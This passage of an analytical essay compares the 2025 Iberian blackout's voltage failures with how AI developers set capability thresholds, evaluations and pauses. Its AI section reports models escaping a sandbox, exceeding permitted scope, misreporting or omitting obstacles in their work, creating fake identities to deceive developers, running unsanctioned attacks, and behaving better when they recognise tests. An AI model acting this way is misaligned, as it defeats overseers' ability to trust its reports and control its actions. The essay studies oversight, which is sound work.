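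Wind and solar plants did not respond independently to voltage, because the rules required them to keep a fixed ratio between reactive and active power. Red Eléctrica found that renewable, cogeneration and waste plants failed to meet even this simpler requirement in about 22 percent of cases. It had proposed that all types of plant control voltage, but the updated rule was still awaiting approval.

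Protection settings also caused some plants to disconnect at high voltages that the rules required them to withstand, or to disconnect instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Like the data centres in Virginia, these plants protected their own equipment but made the wider disturbance worse.

Operators could not see most of the small solar units. Data from two inverter manufacturers show rooftop systems disconnecting as the voltage rose on the transmission grid. The lost output looked to operators like a rise in demand. Red Eléctrica had already detected an unexplained rise of about 845 megawatts after the second oscillation, and later attributed nearly 700 megawatts of it to units smaller than one megawatt.

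Finally, Spain allowed grid voltages up to 435 kilovolts, while the limit in most of Europe was 420. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted voltage and the voltage above which plants could disconnect was therefore zero or five kilovolts, compared with 15 or 20 under the usual European limit. An operator could keep the grid within every voltage limit and still have no protection against a measurement error or a slow tap changer.

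### Twelve failures or one

Red Eléctrica counts the failures that day from N-1 to N-12 and concludes that the incident went far beyond what any grid is built to survive. The count includes the two oscillations, the missing reactive power and the successive plant trips. But many of these failures had a common cause or caused one another, so treating them as twelve independent events makes the blackout look much less likely than it was.

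The Granada transformer was a single element carrying 355 megawatts, just over 1 percent of the load that Spain and Portugal later lost. Its trip raised the voltage further, and the cascade followed 19 seconds later. The grid therefore probably no longer met the N-1 rule by 12:32:57, even though its voltages were within their limits.

### The dispute over responsibility

The Spanish government published its findings on 17 June 2025. Giorgi (2025), in *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*, summarises them as insufficient voltage control, planning failures and premature disconnections, which put responsibility on both the operator and the plants. Red Eléctrica replied the next day that some generators had tripped incorrectly and others had broken the voltage-control rules.

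The utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026) reports that Marina Serrano, head of their association Aelec, repeated in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation and had ignored earlier warnings about voltage. EPRI's review supports parts of this case, but Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the largest utilities, paid for it. The expert panel also has limits as a judge of the dispute. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists one panel member from Red Eléctrica and three from Spain's regulator, the CNMC, but none from a generating company. The panel also declined to assign liability.

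Some of the disagreement over whether plants disconnected too early depends on a few kilovolts. Red Eléctrica calls the first Badajoz trip inappropriate because the voltage was within limits. The last ordinary control-room reading on the line to the plants was 434.0 kilovolts. A faster instrument recorded 435.4 at the moment of the trip, but the trip may already have affected that reading. A plant required to withstand 440 kilovolts would have disconnected too early at either value, while one with a 435-kilovolt requirement might have been allowed to disconnect. The Olive Press (2026) reported that the owners of some plants told the panel they lacked the data to explain their disconnections.

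Each side's criticism of the other has merit. More conventional plants would have given the operator more voltage control, but less than expected if they performed as poorly as those already running. Better performance from the existing plants would also have helped, but the operator regularly receives measurements of their output, so it had reason to question whether they would perform better.

The CNMC has not yet decided the legal question. It expected to close about 50 cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had calculated its first proposed penalties, for minor infringements, with a maximum of €600,000. Only three cases alleged very serious infringements,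 including those against Iberdrola and Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

### Recommendations and progress

The panel wants generators to respond to voltage wherever possible, instead of keeping a fixed ratio of reactive to active power. It recommends that Spain adopt the 420-kilovolt limit, that reactors switch automatically, and that operators see in real time how much reactive power they have left. It also recommends that grid companies check plants' protection settings and investigate unexpected trips during normal operation. Routine checks could have exposed faulty settings before 28 April.

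The panel recommends new requirements for small solar units to stay connected during high voltage, defence plans that react to rapid voltage changes, and tests every three years of the plants that restart the grid after a blackout. The technology for all of this exists, but the recommendations are voluntary and the panel has no mandate to monitor them.

Some of this work was still unfinished in late 2026. In October, the CNMC warned that nobody had ever fully tested the process for restoring the grid, and it asked Red Eléctrica to supervise the restart plants more closely (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

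The clearest change in daily operation was greater use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. These plants can control voltage with existing equipment, but they burn fuel and cost more to run. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reports that in November the CNMC cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payment for 2025 by 84 percent, partly because of the increased use of gas and partly because of forecasting errors. Bryant's review of Australia and other markets found little pressure on operators to avoid excessive caution, but Red Eléctrica now faces such pressure while it is still under investigation for the blackout.

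## AI developers: deciding near limits that are hard to measure

Spain's grid operator could measure voltage precisely, but its voltage limits did not show how close the grid was to collapse. The companies that build the most capable AI models have a harder version of this problem because they have no agreed way to measure how close a model is to causing a disaster. They also decide for themselves whether to train a model further, use it internally or release it.

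AI developers organise these decisions around capability thresholds. Each threshold describes something dangerous that a model might be able to do, and a model that reaches it needs stronger safeguards. Developers test a model before release to judge whether it has reached a threshold.

### What the thresholds require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies to the company's Claude models. Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the newest on 2 December. It has four thresholds:

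- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- A model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely on a model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Models could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

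For each threshold, Anthropic lists its own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and a separate trust must also approve.

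OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal safety group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide. OpenAI (2026) said that this framework remained the foundation when it published a second one in May for its legal duties in California and the European Union.

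Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) uses "critical capability levels". Its tests have alert thresholds meant to give warning before a model can reach a critical level between rounds of testing.

When a flow exceeds its limit, grid operators have to reduce it. An AI developer whose model reaches a threshold is supposed to add safeguards and can then continue. Similarly, a power plant can produce more power once engineers have armed a scheme that disconnects part of the plant during a fault.

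### From a compute buffer to a written argument

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had something close to an operating margin, measured in effective compute. This measure combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms, so tripling both computing power and algorithmic efficiency multiplies effective compute by nine. Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase, and aimed to set its warning tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the dangerous level. A model just below the warning level could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be at only about two-thirds of the dangerous level.

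This buffer was measured in effective compute, and its stated purpose was to cover growth between tests. But effective compute measures what goes into a model rather than its abilities. Nobody had shown that a dangerous ability would appear after a sixfold increase and not a twofold one.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the company could proceed with a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The 2026 policy relies on written arguments instead. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how large it thinks the risks are and why the benefits justify them. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses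 internally poses significantly greater risks.

A schedule set in months doesn't adjust to the speed of research. At the ninefold yearly growth that Anthropic uses as an example, effective compute triples in six months. If progress doubled in speed, to 81-fold a year, effective compute would grow ninefold in six months, which is more than the old buffer. The extra analyses are supposed to cover this gap, but they depend on the company's own judgement that a model is significantly more capable.

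*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, finds the reports valuable for transparency, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI would rather have a company admit its constraints than maintain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### A threshold inside the error bars

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusually specific. The company considers it met if it observes or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, and automation could plausibly account for much of the change. Even so, informed people disagreed in autumn 2026 about whether Anthropic had crossed it.

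METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had unusually broad access to Anthropic's data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The review's main study was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the study's central estimate was about twice the earlier rate of progress, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already passed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version.

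On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The next day, Anthropic told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

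Measurement alone can't show whether a threshold of 2 has been crossed when the interval runs from 1.3 to 3. A grid operator with an estimate that close would subtract a margin from the limit and treat it as exceeded. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's definition similarly let the company act on a forecast before any existing model has clearly crossed the threshold.

Anthropic does not have to stop when a model crosses the threshold. If a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed it and the public version leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must examine the full report. Anthropic has also promised to delay development until it can make a strong safety argument, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind.

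### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's decision not to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra came at the end of two difficult months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model |
| 18 August | News that OpenAI has paused frontier training |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as its first Critical model |
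| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI based its August statement on a few days of test results and on expert assessments. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it. By the time of *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had more evidence and now believed that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger safeguards.

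OpenAI had planned to launch the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). This time the obstacle to release was the model's conduct, whereas the Preparedness Framework's categories describe capabilities. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope it had permission to work in and the other whether it reported its own actions accurately. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

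The public explanation, as the press reported it, gave the direction of the results but no scores. Nor did it include the number of test runs, the lowest acceptable score, or whether OpenAI had fixed that score beforehand. These details matter. If improper actions rose from 10 to 15 in 500 runs, the difference could easily be chance. The same percentages in 50,000 runs would be clear evidence of a worse model. (These numbers are invented.)

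Jackson (2026) writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

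OpenAI shelved one model that did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, and released another that also did worse on two tests. The released model's decline may well have been smaller or less dangerous, and OpenAI had a partial remedy for it. Outsiders can't check this without the scores and the standard OpenAI used to judge them.

In both cases the published comparison was with the previous model, which was not a very reassuring baseline. Jackson describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, released the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, which found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments disputing accurate security reviews. Comparing each model only with the one before it can also miss a gradual decline. If each version were 5 percent worse than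 the last, too little for the tests to detect, the tenth would be 63 percent worse than the original.

### Models that recognise a test

According to its system card, the safety document published with the model, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz quoted the card in a November review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the same problem among the limitations of its assessment.

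Suppose a model acts improperly in 2 percent of tasks that it takes to be real and in 0.2 percent of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate is

0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 2% = 0.56%

That is less than a third of the rate in real use. If a later version behaves identically but recognises 95 percent of tests, the measured rate halves to 0.29 percent, although nothing has improved. Running more tests makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the error. Similarly, the confidence level behind an Australian flow limit describes the simulated cases, not the real grid.

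A simulation can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use, since the model might behave worse when nothing is at stake. GPT-6 Astra often seemed aware that it was in a simulation. Robert Kirk of the AI Security Institute still found its attacks concerning, because the model's reasoning was uncertain and it also attacked targets it had described as real.

Capability tests have a different problem, which is that models may outgrow them. METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models could succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That task length was doubling about every 3.6 months. At this pace, models would reach 100-hour tasks in about seven months, and evaluators have to write, time and check such tasks before using them. Task length is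 the nearest thing AI has to a common unit of capability, but no one knows at what length a model would be dangerous.

### Lists of failures and models of them

Developers have begun to borrow methods from other safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for success) continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI acknowledges that such cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

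In 2011 the safety engineer Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases more broadly, because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. Her objection is especially strong when one company builds the model, tests it and judges the argument. The comparison with power grids that follows is an inference from the grid cases, and neither OpenAI nor Leveson makes it.

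Grid operators begin with a list of contingencies. The AI counterpart is a set of threat models, which describe how a model could cause great harm. The lists differ between companies. OpenAI first declared a model Critical in cybersecurity, but Anthropic's four thresholds do not include a separate one for it. Grid lists are incomplete too, as the blackouts in South Australia and Spain showed. But a grid has a finite number of lines, transformers and plants, so engineers can at least work through the loss of each one. AI developers have no such inventory from which to list possible failures. Anthropic's Risk Report includes the claim that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

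The larger difference is that AI developers have no equations for predicting from a model's design whether it will deceive its users. Grid engineers can calculate a generator's swing from its equations of motion and compare the result with a recording, as Bonneville's engineers did after the August 1996 outage. AI developers extrapolate from earlier models instead, and Anthropic warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models are scaled up.

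OpenAI has suggested a common measure for AI developers, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org. Developers would use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached an agreed threshold. The proposal does not set the threshold. Perplexity could stand in for several risks at once, somewhat like Ireland's cap on wind, solar and imports. Ireland's operators can check their cap with simulations, but nobody can yet check a perplexity threshold that way.

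### Buffers and retreats

Each part of Australia's operating margin covers a named source of error. The nearest current counterpart in AI is a 14-day waiting period that Anthropic announced on 30 November. It begins after the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and delays using that model in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the period as experimental. The waiting period is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

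Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). If each model helps to build the next and a generation takes 90 days, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 16 percent, and the recommended wait would lengthen it by 67 to 100 percent. Anthropic may later extend the 14-day wait. But neither figure comes with an error it is meant to cover, such as the time needed to discover a fault in a new model, so nobody can say whether 14 days is enough.

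OpenAI's decision in August more closely parallels NERC's old rule on unknown operating states. The company acted because it could not rule out that Astra was dangerous, rather than waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives that finding and a security incident as its reasons for slowing down. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if safety and security work is not far enough along. During the delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, The Straits Times reports.

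An AI developer can pull back more easily than a grid operator in one respect, because stopping a training run doesn't cut off anyone's electricity and customers can keep using the existing models. The loss is mostly commercial. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Unlike NERC's rule, though, the companies' decisions had no fixed deadline and no published test for when it is safe to resume. Pausing training also leaves existing models in place, and the model that escaped its sandbox in the summer had never been released.

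### Stages, trials and their evidence

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out three stages. Researchers first keep a model in closed environments, then the company tests its alignment and monitors it during internal use, and finally outside customers get access. Anthropic also reviews models before internal deployment. These steps resemble Ireland's practice of trying a higher limit before making it permanent.

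Internal use of an AI model can produce far more evidence about ordinary failures than 232 hours of high wind can, but it is still weak evidence about rare ones. If 3,000 independent runs produce no serious failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a model doing ten million tasks a day would have about 10,000 serious failures each day.

Ireland's steps were small and easy to reverse, whereas a new AI model may differ from the last in ways nobody has measured. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall a copy that someone has stolen.

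### Reporting incidents

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report them within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Fines for a first violation go up to $1 million, at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for investigating such incidents and reporting them externally.

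One of Jackson's examples shows why a legal deadline is needed. OpenAI's agents gained access to Australian government medical data, and the company apparently did not tell officials for weeks.

Reports on grid incidents often contain recordings that engineers elsewhere can use to test their own models. A notice that an AI incident happened helps a regulator count such events, but other developers would need to know the model's task, what access it had and what it did at each step to learn more from the incident. Companies have commercial and security reasons to withhold much of that information.

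### Evaluators without a veto

Grid regulators can order changes and impose penalties. Outside evaluators of AI have no comparable authority, although they gained much better access in 2026. Anthropic now gives embedded evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations.

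Greater access has improved the evidence available to evaluators. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, it had outside access to the model and some information from Anthropic, which could also review and edit the text. METR saw far more for the October assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

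Secrecy is common on grids too, but a grid regulator can usually demand the full record.

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it, because a company that holds back a model can lose customers to rivals that don't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei considers stopping AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable". Under the present agreements, evaluators who believe a model is too dangerous can say so in public, subject to redactions, but can't delay its release.
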